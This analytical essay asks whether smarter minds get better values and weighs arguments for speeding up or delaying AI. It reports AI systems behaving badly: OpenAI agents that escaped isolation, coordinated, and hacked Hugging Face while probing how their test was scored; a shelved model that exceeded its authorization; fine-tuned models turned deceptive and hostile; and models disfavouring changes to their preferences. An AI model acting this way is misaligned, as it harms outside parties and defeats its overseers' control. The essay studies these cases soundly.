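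Education probably helped with these things, but not necessarily by giving people new final goals. Someone who already dislikes suffering may stop boiling lobsters alive when she learns that they can probably feel pain, just as the factory planner turned its filters on when it learned more about breakdowns. Countries also grew richer as they became better educated, and enslaved people and women fought for their own freedom, so it's hard to tell how much of the progress came from education.

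Aaronson's boldest example is the Second World War, which he calls a "civilization-scale test of the Orthogonality Thesis". He says Nazi professors were mostly second-raters who resented better colleagues, such as Max Planck and David Hilbert, who despised Hitler. He names Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan as among the few exceptions. The Allies had Alan Turing, John von Neumann, Niels Bohr and many others. Aaronson thinks the more moral side won partly because its morality attracted more intelligent people.

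Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark had both won Nobel Prizes in physics before they campaigned for Hitler and against "Jewish physics". According to T-invariant's *Serving a Criminal Regime* (2025), many professors joined the Nazi Party before it took power in 1933, and universities volunteered their allegiance within months. Many of the scientists who helped the Allies were Jewish refugees whom the Nazis had dismissed from their posts and would have murdered, so they didn't need unusual moral insight to choose a side. The winning side also included Stalin's Soviet Union, which did much of the fighting.

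Larger samples are more useful than lists of famous scientists. In *Hysteresis and Selection in the Rise of Fascism*, Bosshart, Deter and colleagues (2026) digitized the surviving membership cards of about 11 million Nazi Party members and linked more than 46,000 of them to the SS, the party's elite paramilitary force. They found that SS members were younger and better educated than other party members. The SS members also seem to have been more fanatical, judging by how often they wore Nazi insignia in their membership photographs.

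The SS required proof of education for its higher ranks, so its educated officers aren't evidence that education made people fanatics. Education also isn't the same as intelligence. But if education reliably gave people better goals, the SS should have struggled to find educated recruits who were also committed Nazis. Civil servants and teachers were also prominent among those who rushed to join the party after the election of March 1933. Some of them probably joined because they could see that the Nazis would win.

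Aaronson is less confident than his example suggests. In *My podcast with Dan Faggella*, he calls the Golden Rule a plausible candidate for a moral principle that every thriving civilization would accept, but he adds in the comments that he has never expressed confidence in moral realism. In a later post, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he writes that he "failed to see as far ahead" as those who warned about AI, and that the least he can do is update his views.

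### Crime and cooperation

Studies of crime find a correlation between intelligence and better behaviour. *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?* (Frisell, Pawitan and Långström, 2012) covers 700,514 Swedish men who took an intelligence test for military service at about the age of 18. Men with higher scores were less likely to have a conviction for a violent crime. Adjusting for their families' social and economic position barely changed the coefficient in the statistical model, from −0.19 to −0.18.

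The link fell to −0.10 in comparisons between full brothers. Nearly half of it may therefore come from things that brothers share, such as parents, neighbourhood and some of their genes. Errors in the test also weaken comparisons between brothers, so the true share is probably smaller. The rest could still have causes other than better values. Intelligent men can usually earn more without breaking the law, so they have more to lose, and those who do commit crimes may be better at avoiding conviction.

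Total harm also depends on how much damage each offender does, not only on the number of offenders. An intelligent person can do much more harm, and Aaronson concedes that the world would have been better if A. Q. Khan had never learned how to build nuclear weapons. If intelligence made people half as likely to do something terrible but ten times as destructive when they did, the average harm per person would be five times as great.

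For cooperation there is experimental evidence, which makes it easier to see what intelligence contributes. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, had 792 people, mostly students, play repeated games for money. In some sessions they grouped players by their scores on an intelligence test, without telling them how they had chosen the groups. The main game was a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs for each round:

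| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 48 | 12 |
| You defect | 50 | 25 |

After each round, the same pair had a 75% chance of playing another. The two groups cooperated about equally often at first. By the end, the high-scoring group was cooperating 80–90% of the time, while the low-scoring group remained at about 40%.

Players in the low-scoring group were more likely to defect just after both players had cooperated. This won them 2 extra points immediately but usually lost them more later, when their partners stopped cooperating. Proto and colleagues compare this behavior to "goal neglect", in which people can state a rule but fail to apply it. High-scoring players were better at sticking to a profitable strategy, and they punished defectors at least as reliably.

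The high-scoring players didn't seem to have kinder motives. When Proto and colleagues asked players whether they cooperated because it felt right or made them feel nice, the two groups gave similar answers. In games with only a 50% chance of another round, the difference in behaviour mostly disappeared, and both groups cooperated little apart from one unusual session. If intelligence had made people value cooperation for its own sake, the high-scoring group should have kept cooperating when it paid less.

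In a follow-up experiment reported in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players each other's test scores. This reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because more intelligent players had less trust in partners who scored lower. In another game, where players had to coordinate but preferred different outcomes, more intelligent players tried to force the outcome they preferred. The players were students with modest differences in ability, playing for small sums. But the results suggest that intelligent people cooperate best with partners they consider their equals, which is discouraging for humans who hope to cooperate with a superintelligence.

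### Do ethicists behave better?

Moral reflection might improve people even if general intelligence doesn't. Professional ethicists spend their careers thinking about right and wrong, so they make a good test case. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Behavior of Ethicists*, combined 17 measures of how ethicists behave compared with other philosophers. These are some of their results:

| Behaviour | Ethicists | Other philosophers |
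|---|---|---|
| Did not reply to a student's email | 38.3% | 40.8% |
| Did not pay a conference fee | 25.8% | 24.4% |
| Ate the meat of a mammal at their last evening meal | 37.3% | 33.3% |
| Reported giving less than 3% of their income to charity | 33.7% | 57.9% |
| All observations combined | 20.8% | 21.1% |

The combined figures cover about 18,000 observations, and the difference is so small that it could easily be due to chance. The charity result is less impressive than it looks because professors outside philosophy reported giving about as much as the ethicists. Ethics books were more likely than other philosophy books to be missing from libraries.

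The answers about meat are especially relevant to whether people act on their moral knowledge. In a survey of 573 professors, 60% of ethicists rated regularly eating mammals as morally bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors in other subjects. But the ethicists did not eat very differently. At their last evening meal, 37% had eaten a mammal, compared with 33% of other philosophers and 45% of professors in other subjects.

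Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner later studied 417 professors in German-speaking countries and found much the same on most issues. On vegetarianism, however, ethicists held stricter views and also reported eating less meat. Open Culture's *Do Ethicists Behave Better Than the Rest of Us?* (2019) discusses the study.

Schwitzgebel and Rust mostly measured what was easy to count. They acknowledge that ethicists might be gentler with their children or better at resisting a false ideology. The people who become ethicists might also have behaved worse if they hadn't studied ethics. All the professors were highly educated, so the comparison can't show what happens when someone becomes much more intelligent.

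An experiment with students had a more encouraging result. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (*Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, 2020) assigned 1,332 students to a class on either the ethics of factory-farmed meat or the ethics of charity, and later examined campus restaurant receipts for 495 of them. The share of larger purchases that included meat fell from 52% to 45% in the group that discussed meat and stayed at 52% in the other group. This suggests that moral arguments can change what people do, but these students probably already cared somewhat about animals, and the class might have worked as much through a moving video or peer pressure as through reasoning.

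### What AI models prefer

AI models allow a more direct test, because researchers can put the same questions to weak and strong models. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and asked which one the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated each question and swapped the order of the options, in case a model tended to choose whichever came first.

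They then looked for a set of utilities, or scores, that would explain each model's choices. The method gives every outcome *x* an average utility μ<sub>*x*</sub> and a variance σ<sub>*x*</sub>², which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ<sub>*x*</sub> − μ<sub>*y*</sub>) / √(σ<sub>*x*</sub>² + σ<sub>*y*</sub>²)),

where Φ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. For example, if *x* has an average utility of 1 and *y* has 0.2, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 79% of the time.

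These utilities predicted larger models' choices more accurately than smaller models'. Larger models were also less likely to have circular preferences, the kind a money pump exploits. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples of outcomes formed such a cycle. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire, and the largest models gave the answer with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

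The models' utilities became more alike as the models became more capable, which is the finding closest to the convergence assumption. Mazeika and colleagues listed each model's utilities in the same order and used cosine similarity to measure how closely the lists pointed in the same direction. Models with high scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, had much more similar utilities than models with low scores, even when different companies had made them.

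But the preferences they shared weren't all good. Mazeika and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade about 10 American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans. The models' political preferences clustered together on the left. Some other preferences changed with capability and some didn't:

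| Preference | In more capable models |
|---|---|
| For gaining power by coercion | Weaker, with some exceptions |
| For gaining power without coercion | About the same |
| For spreading copies of themselves or similar AIs | About the same |
| Against having their own preferences reversed | Stronger |

The first of these is good news. The last fits the argument that agents with stable goals try to keep them, though Mazeika and colleagues point out that it doesn't show models actively resist such changes.

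Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models' preferences converge because developers train them on much of the same text. If larger models learn more accurately from that text, they should end up more alike, whether or not the values in it are good. The researchers didn't test this explanation. The 23 models also aren't independent of each other, because several come from the same companies and many had similar training after the initial training on text.

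Critics have doubted whether the choices reveal values at all. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that small changes in how researchers ask questions can greatly change a model's apparent values. In its case study, the ranking of human lives depended heavily on forcing the model to choose. A model cannot answer that two lives are equally valuable if its only options are "A" and "B".

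The calculation can also make a small preference look enormous. To compare lives in different countries, Mazeika and colleagues fitted utility curves of the form U(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*, where *N* is the number of lives. If two countries have the same *a*, the exchange rate between them is *e*<sup>Δ*b*/*a*</sup>, where Δ*b* is the difference between their values of *b*. Suppose, as an invented example, that Δ*b* is 0.46, *a* is 0.2 and each utility has a variance of 0.5. When the numbers of lives were equal, the model would choose the favoured country only about 68% of the time, but the exchange rate would be *e*<sup>2.3</sup>, or about 10 to 1. A dramatic exchange rate may therefore partly reflect a low *a*, which means that the number of lives has little effect on the model's choices.

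The convergence between models is harder to explain as an artifact of the method, since random answers wouldn't become more alike. But it was measured in answers to questionnaires. It supports the claim that capable models trained in similar ways have similar preferences, and gives little reason to think those preferences are good.

### Bad behaviour that spreads

Another experiment tests how firmly a capable model holds any good values it seems to have. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't warn the user. There was no discussion of ethics in the examples. Afterwards, the model sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans, gave dangerous advice and tried to deceive people. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, it gave such answers about 20%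 of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did.

The researchers also trained a model on the same kind of code, but in conversations where the user asked for flawed code to use in a security class. That model didn't become broadly harmful, so the code itself wasn't the cause. The model trained on the first set of examples seems to have learned something more general, such as how to behave like an assistant that doesn't care about its users.

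An expanded version of the research, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, appeared in *Nature* in January 2026. It reported harmful answers in up to half of cases with GPT-4.1, a more capable model than GPT-4o. Greater capability evidently did not protect the model, and may have made it easier for the model to generalize from the examples.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, investigated why the behaviour spreads. To train a model to behave badly on only one topic, they had to add a penalty for changing its behaviour elsewhere. Without the penalty, the model became harmful in general. This general solution fitted the training examples more efficiently than the narrow one and was more stable.

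These results give optimists some support. If bad behaviour spreads between areas, good behaviour may too, so developers might not have to teach a model the right response to every situation. Railton's suggestion that ethical and general learning are connected would gain some support if models learned good character as a whole. But the same connection can make a model bad as a whole, and becoming bad didn't noticeably stop the retrained models from being capable. Aaronson expects that separating intelligence from good goals normally takes effort, but here it took 6,000 examples, a tiny amount compared with the text a model is first trained on.

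### Do stronger models behave better?

Developers test their models for dishonesty, willingness to help with crimes and other bad behaviour, and publish many of the results in reports called system cards. Newer and more capable models often do better on these tests. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview described the model as the company's best-aligned so far, meaning roughly that it most reliably behaved as its developers intended. The same system card said that the model probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any the company had released.

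These two judgements are compatible because a more capable model, like a more intelligent criminal, can do more damage when it misbehaves, and people also trust it with more important work. Better test results support the case for acceleration only if misbehaviour becomes rarer faster than it becomes more dangerous.

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that hundreds of agents had taken part. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another but had found a way to exchange messages. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test scored them. They cooperated very well with each other, at the expense of a company that had nothing to do with their task.

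In September, OpenAI abandoned its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026). It was one of the most advanced models any company had built, and OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to want it to pass its safety tests.

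We can't infer from either event how often strong models misbehave, because companies run an enormous number of tasks and the failures make the news. Most older models couldn't have broken into another company, so the fact that they never did doesn't show that they had better goals. But the events count against the idea that current frontier models are capable enough to be safe without further work.

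The good test results need the same caution. A capable model may behave better because it recognizes that it is being tested. If more capable models are better at recognizing tests, their scores could improve even if their behaviour elsewhere stayed the same.

### How to separate the possible causes

Suppose that stronger models really do behave better on the whole. At least three things could explain it:

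- **Training data.** People have written a great deal in praise of honesty and kindness, and larger models learn more from it.
- **Alignment training.** Developers deliberately reward good behaviour. They have become better at this over the same years in which models became more capable, and a capable model may also understand better what they want.
- **Intelligence itself.** A more capable model may work out which goals are worth having, whatever its developers and its training data encourage.

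Only the last of these explanations is the convergence assumption. The other two depend on people writing the right text or choosing the right rewards, and a developer who wanted a cruel model could use the same methods to make one. Ordinary comparisons between old and new models can't separate the three, because data, alignment training and capability have all changed together.

An experiment could separately vary a model's size, the text it learns from and its further training. Researchers would train small, medium and large models from scratch, half on ordinary text and half on text edited so that its narrators admire cruelty and betrayal. They would then train some models in each group to be kind, train others to be cruel, and leave the rest alone. With three sizes, two kinds of text and three options for further training, they would need at least 18 models.

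The most useful results would come from the models whose text or training pushed them towards bad behaviour. Each explanation makes a different prediction about what happens as those models get larger:

| Main cause of good behaviour | Cruel text, no further training | Ordinary text, trained to be cruel |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | More reliably cruel | Mostly kind, despite the training |
| Alignment training | No consistent change | More reliably cruel |
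| Intelligence itself | Kinder | Kinder |

All three causes might contribute, and the experiment could estimate how much each one matters. If the largest models became kind even when everything in their training pushed against kindness, that would be strong evidence for the convergence assumption.

Nobody has published such an experiment on a large scale, but the experiments on emergent misalignment roughly match the last column. GPT-4.1 became harmful more often than GPT-4o, the opposite of what we would expect if intelligence corrected the models' goals. The comparison is imperfect because both models had already gone through alignment training and they differ in more than capability.

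In the full experiment, text that praises cruelty might also describe people less accurately, and so produce less capable models. Researchers would have to check that models of the same size performed equally well on ordinary tasks. If even careful editing of the text could never achieve this, Railton's hypothesis would look more plausible. Researchers would also have to measure behaviour in situations that the models couldn't recognize as tests, and where behaving well meant giving something up. Otherwise a large model with cruel goals might give the answers it predicted the researchers wanted.

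## Which arguments for acceleration survive without convergence?

Several arguments for acceleration survive without the convergence assumption, because they don't depend on smarter minds having better values. An accelerationist who drops the assumption accepts that a very capable AI might have bad goals. Whether to hurry then depends on how likely bad goals are, how much the world would lose if an AI had them, and what good or harm waiting would do.

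### A model of speed and delay

Let a future in which AI has good values be worth 1. The model needs four more quantities:

- *p* is the chance of good values if AI comes fast.
- *q* is the chance of good values if AI comes slowly.
- *v* is the worth of a future in which AI has other values.
- *d* is the share of value that delay loses, for instance because people die before AI can cure them.

Speed is better than delay when

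*p* + (1 − *p*)*v* > (1 − *d*)(*q* + (1 − *q*)*v*).

If every sufficiently intelligent AI becomes good, *p* and *q* are both 1, and the condition reduces to 1 > 1 − *d*. Any loss from delay then favours speed, because caution cannot make a good AI any more likely.

Now suppose that *p* is 0.70 and *q* is 0.75, so that going slowly raises the chance of good values by five percentage points. (These figures are invented.) The answer depends heavily on *v*:

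| Worth of a future with other values (*v*) | Delay is better if it loses less than |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 12% |
| 0 | 6.7% |
| 0.25 | 4.6% |
| 0.9 | 0.5% |
| 1 | Nothing (any cost favours speed) |

A negative *v* means a future worse than an empty universe, such as one full of suffering digital minds.

Speed can also be the better choice when the outlook is bad. If *p* and *q* are both 0.30 and *v* is 0, AI will probably ruin the future, but waiting doesn't make that any less likely and still has a downside. A pessimist who thinks extra time would achieve nothing can therefore consistently favour speed. The exception is a future with an expected value below zero, which is worth postponing.

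### Cures for people alive today

Bostrom, who named the orthogonality thesis, has also written one of the most detailed arguments for hurrying. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. The argument relies on *d* and does not assume that intelligence improves anyone's goals.

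He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people alive today have about 40 years left on average. If medicine could hold everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

where *x* is the chance that AI kills everyone. That is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

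But people could also launch later, after more safety research. Bostrom's next model assumes that this research removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk each year. People should then wait until the risk has fallen to

(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)/(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*),

where *m*<sub>0</sub> is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), *m*<sub>1</sub> is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which the risk falls. If research removes 10% of the risk each year, *r* is about 0.105 and people should launch once the risk is down to 19%. Another year of research would then cut the risk by about two percentage points, which is roughly what a year of ordinary deaths would cost. His formula gives these waiting times:

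| Risk if launched today | Research removes 1% of the risk a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

If research makes AI safer very slowly, people should launch it at once, even with a 50% risk of killing everyone, because they would die of old age before the risk fell much. If research is very fast, they don't need to wait long.

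The model probably exaggerates the harm of a short delay. Bostrom assumes a constant death rate that gives people an average of 40 more years, which means that 2.5% of them die each year. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of the world's population. At that rate, if research removed 10% of the risk each year, people should wait until the risk had fallen to about 6%. The death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, so if the delay is long, they should probably stop waiting when the risk is between 6% and 19%.

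Based on his more elaborate models, Bostrom suggests moving quickly until the first systems capable enough to be dangerous exist, then pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment. He expects safety research to go fastest just after such systems exist, because researchers can then study them directly. He also notes that the best launch date differs between people, since the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch than people who are young and comfortable.

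The main objection is that the calculation counts only people who are already alive, a limit Bostrom states openly. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* worried that people would quote it in favour of acceleration anyway, and Bostrom replied that he was examining one component of a more complicated moral view. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström nevertheless treats the paper as an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

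If future generations count equally, *d* is close to zero. If civilization could last a billion years, a ten-year delay would lose about one part in a hundred million of that time. The delay would be worthwhile even if it raised the chance of a good future by only a thousandth of a percentage point. Bostrom himself made this argument in his 2003 essay "Astronomical Waste".

*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* replies that nobody accepts this reasoning elsewhere. A government could not persuade anyone to accept a catastrophic war by calculating its benefits over the next billion years, since experts can't agree on what a housing policy will do in twenty years. This is a good reason to distrust most forecasts about the far future. It is a weaker reason to distrust forecasts about the effects of extinction, because if everyone dies, we can be sure that no human descendants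 will live in any later century.

Even if we count only living people, the case for acceleration depends on how much a delay would reduce risk. *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* considers a ten-year pause that would cut the risk of catastrophe from 2% to 1%. At about 68 million deaths a year, 680 million people, or 8.3% of everyone alive, would die during the pause. The post assumes that AI-enabled medicine could have saved them, which makes the loss far greater than the benefit of a one-point reduction in risk. A commenter, whose old estimate was the source of the 2%, agreed that a pause is bad for living people if it removes less than about one percentage point of risk per year, but expected it to remove notably more. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* accepts the same kind of trade-off. It supports a one-year delay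 that cuts the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cuts it by one.

### Could an AI with other values have moral worth?

Unlike an asteroid, an AI that killed everyone would presumably still exist afterward and might build a civilization of its own. If artificial minds can be happy, and their happiness counts as much as ours, *v* could be well above zero, in which case delaying AI would protect less value.

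The AI researcher Matthew Barnett defends this possibility in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024). He argues that consciousness is probably not rare, since octopuses and humans both seem to have it even though their last common ancestor was a primitive worm that lived more than 530 million years ago. He also expects AI systems that learn from human writing to pick up human ideas about what is valuable, even if they don't share our exact preferences. An odd goal needn't make a life worthless, because a conscious machine might get real satisfaction from making a paperclip, as a person can from owning a luxury watch. Humans mostly spend their wealth on themselves and their families, so a future under human control might not be especially generous.

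Paul Christiano asked in a 2018 post which AI systems we should be glad to have as successors, even if they weren't aligned with human wishes. He called an AI a good successor if he would rather hand it the world than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If extinction is worth 0 and aligned AI is worth 1, such a successor has a *v* above 0.9. He didn't think every AI would qualify. He found an "automated PepsiCo" spreading through the universe and maximizing something like profit as realistic as the AI making strange new art that people imagine when they compare AI to our children. His very uncertain guess was that AI pursuing its own goals might recover a quarter of the value we would lose by failing to align it.

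The best objection to Barnett came from a commenter on his post, who expects most of the value in the future to come from agents who deliberately try to create it. If a computer designed to run happy minds produces 100 times as much wellbeing as one whose programs happen to enjoy their work, then devoting 1% of all computers to happy minds would produce slightly more wellbeing than the other 99%. The total would then depend mostly on whether anyone in charge wants to run happy minds. The commenter expects thoughtful humans to come closer than AI systems to agreeing with him about what is good, because current training methods may give the systems distorted values.

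Barnett replied that happiness counts the same whatever the motive behind it, so an AI that selfishly gave itself intense pleasure would add as much wellbeing as one that gave the same pleasure to someone else. The commenter answered that selfish agents have little reason to create new minds, and that AI systems may want particular outcomes without caring about their own experiences. Neither of them can show what *v* is. Barnett is right that we shouldn't assume it is zero, but the example of the happy computers suggests it could be very low even if the machines are conscious.

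Uncertainty about *v* is also a reason to wait. If we build aligned AI first, we can study the question and still hand over control later, but we probably couldn't take control back from an AI that had seized it. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* reports that Christiano preferred aligned AI for this reason and regarded a good successor as a plan B.

The moral worth of AI can also support caution, because a company in a hurry could both endanger humanity and mistreat its AI systems. Bradley and Saad (2024) argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that if we create AI systems that deserve moral consideration, it will be extremely hard both to keep them from threatening humanity and to avoid mistreating them.

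The entrepreneur Dan Faggella sets a higher standard with his idea of a "worthy successor", a mind so capable and morally valuable that we would gladly let it decide the future in our place. Setting this standard doesn't imply that the next AI will meet it. Someone who adopts it has a reason to check whether a system meets it before giving up control, and checking takes time.

Accelerationists often combine the worth of artificial minds with the benefits to living people. The two arguments use different measures of value, however. If all minds count equally, now and in the future, *v* may be high but *d* is tiny. If only people alive today count, *d* is much larger, but an AI that kills them all gives them nothing, even if it is very happy afterwards. With *p* at 0.70 and *q* at 0.75, a ten-year delay looks like this:

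| Whose good counts | *v* | Cost of a ten-year delay | Highest cost at which delay is better | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All minds, present and future | 0.9 | 0.000001% | 0.5% | Delay |
| Only people alive today | 0 | 8.3% | 6.7% | Speed, narrowly |
| *v* from the first row, cost from the second | 0.9 | 8.3% | 0.5% | Speed, easily |

Speed looks like an easy choice in the last row only because the row includes artificial minds in the outcome where AI kills us but leaves future minds out of the losses from waiting. Someone may reasonably care about both living people and all future minds, but they have to measure each option both ways and then decide how to weigh the results.

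### Intelligence as a good in itself

Some accelerationists, including Land, think more intelligence is good whatever its goals, and whether or not the AI is happy or kind. Others say much the same of complexity. On this view, an AI with inhuman goals is as valuable as one with humane goals, so *v* is 1 and no evidence that AI would have bad goals could count against acceleration.

But this makes speed better only by *d*, which is tiny for anyone who cares about intelligence across the whole future. If intelligent machines will fill the universe for a billion years, it hardly matters whether they arrive in 2030 or 2040. Even a very small doubt about the view can also reverse the result. If *v* is 0.999 instead of 1, and delay still raises the chance of good values from 70% to 75%, delay is worthwhile unless it reduces the future's value by more than about 0.005%.

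This doubt is hard to avoid, because even people who greatly value intelligence usually care what an agent does with it. If supporters reply that very intelligent minds would probably use their intelligence well, their argument still depends on the machines' goals.

### Training in good values

An accelerationist can accept that AI has whatever values its training gives it and argue that *p* is high because developers are already good at training. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* points out that language models have become better at doing what users want and at keeping to their safety guidelines, and finds no evidence that this is an elaborate deception.

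A higher *p* strengthens the case for speed because it leaves less for delay to achieve. If *p* is 0.98 and *v* is 0, even a delay that made AI perfectly safe would be a mistake if it lost more than 2% of the value at stake. For people alive today, a 2% loss is about two and a half years of deaths. If *p* is 0.70, a perfectly effective delay could justify a loss of up to 30%.

The same post argues that delay wouldn't raise *q* much. Planes, elevators and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed it. Thinking about them for a long time in advance would have achieved much less. If AI is similar, a pause would interrupt the process that makes it safe.

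This is a strong argument about ordinary failures. After a plane crash, investigators can examine the wreckage and engineers can change the next plane. But if a superintelligent AI disempowered humanity, nobody would be able to fix the next version. We can learn from weaker systems only if they fail in the same ways as stronger ones. The behaviour of today's models is some evidence that they do, but OpenAI's agents had presumably gone through much the same kind of training before they broke into Hugging Face.

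A defender of acceleration can fairly answer that the Hugging Face attack supports learning from experience, because the developers discovered the problem and could work on it. But they need enough time to do that before the next, more capable system arrives. A commenter on the post similarly noted that people find it harder to adapt when technology changes very quickly. Learning from use is a reason not to stop, but it doesn't show that going faster than we do now would be better.

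Successful training also doesn't guarantee good values. *AI alignment shouldn't be conflated with AI moral achievement* distinguishes making AI do what people want from making sure AI development is ethical. An AI that does what a cruel dictator wants is aligned with him. If developers have a 90% chance of making AI do what its owners want, and the owners have an 80% chance of wanting something good, *p* is about 72%.

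### Losing the lead to someone worse

Another common argument is that a pause would only let less careful companies or more oppressive governments get there first. This is an argument about *q*. Suppose a careful company has a 70% chance of building AI with good values if it hurries and an 80% chance if it pauses. Its rival has only a 60% chance. If the rival overtakes the company with probability *s* during the pause, then

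*q* = 0.8(1 − *s*) + 0.6*s* = 0.8 − 0.2*s*.

The pause does more harm than good if *s* is above 50%, even before we count the cost of delay.

The argument for accelerating so that the wrong country doesn't build superintelligence first makes sense only if convergence is false. If every superintelligence arrived at good values by itself, a dictator's would be as good as anyone else's, and it wouldn't matter who won. Anyone who makes this argument is assuming that the builders of a superintelligence affect its values or whom it obeys.

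The argument is weak because everyone in the race can use it. If two companies each think the other is more reckless, both will hurry, and each will see the other's hurry as proof that it was right. As in the prisoner's dilemma, both would prefer a slower race, but neither will slow down alone. The argument also supports staying ahead of a rival more than it supports acceleration in general. A company with a two-year lead could spend one year of it on safety and still finish first.

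Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new government powers and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he says it is unclear who is ahead now and that any lead is only a few months. If the leading projects are level, their countries could agree to stop large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that the biggest computing centres are idle. Defenders of the rivalry argument reply that a country might cheat by moving its work into secret laboratories. It is a practical question whether inspectors could catch this, and the answer doesn't depend on whether a superintelligence could discover good values.

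### What a case for delay still has to show

A case for slowing down has to show that *q* is higher than *p* by enough to outweigh what is lost by delaying. Refuting the convergence assumption shows only that *p* might be below 1, though critics of accelerationism sometimes write as if that were enough.

*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* argues that if humans will eventually hand over control to AI anyway, postponing the handover isn't enough unless it puts us on a better course that lasts. This demand is reasonable, but it could be met. If researchers used the time to learn how to give AI good values, and those systems then kept their values, the effect could last as long as the systems did. The post calls a permanent and predictable effect of this kind an extraordinarily strong claim. But the claim that delay would make no difference also needs support, because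 it implies that years of extra safety research would achieve nothing lasting.

The post also defends a presumption of liberty, under which people should be free to innovate unless there is a good case against it. This would put the burden of proof on those who want a pause. People usually accept such a presumption when innovators risk their own money and health, but less readily when a few companies risk everyone's lives, so it can't settle the question alone.

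How people delay AI matters too. Bostrom lists many ways in which a pause could backfire:

- People might pause too early, decide that it was pointless and refuse to do it again when it would help.
- A ban with an exemption for national security could push research into the military.
- Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances with dangerous speed when it ends.
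- A government might build an oppressive system of surveillance to enforce the ban.
- A temporary pause might become permanent, so that nobody ever gets the cures.

None of these is certain, and he notes that campaigns for a pause could also do good, for instance by attracting money to safety research. But each lowers *q* or raises *d*, so a critic of acceleration has to take them into account.

Whether a delay is worthwhile can depend on its length, even if nobody's views about AI change. A ten-year halt reduces the value of a good outcome for people alive today by about 8.3%. If *p* is 0.70 and *v* is 0, the halt is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of good values to more than 76%. A three-month pause reduces that value by about 0.2%, so raising the chance to 70.2% would be enough to make it worthwhile.
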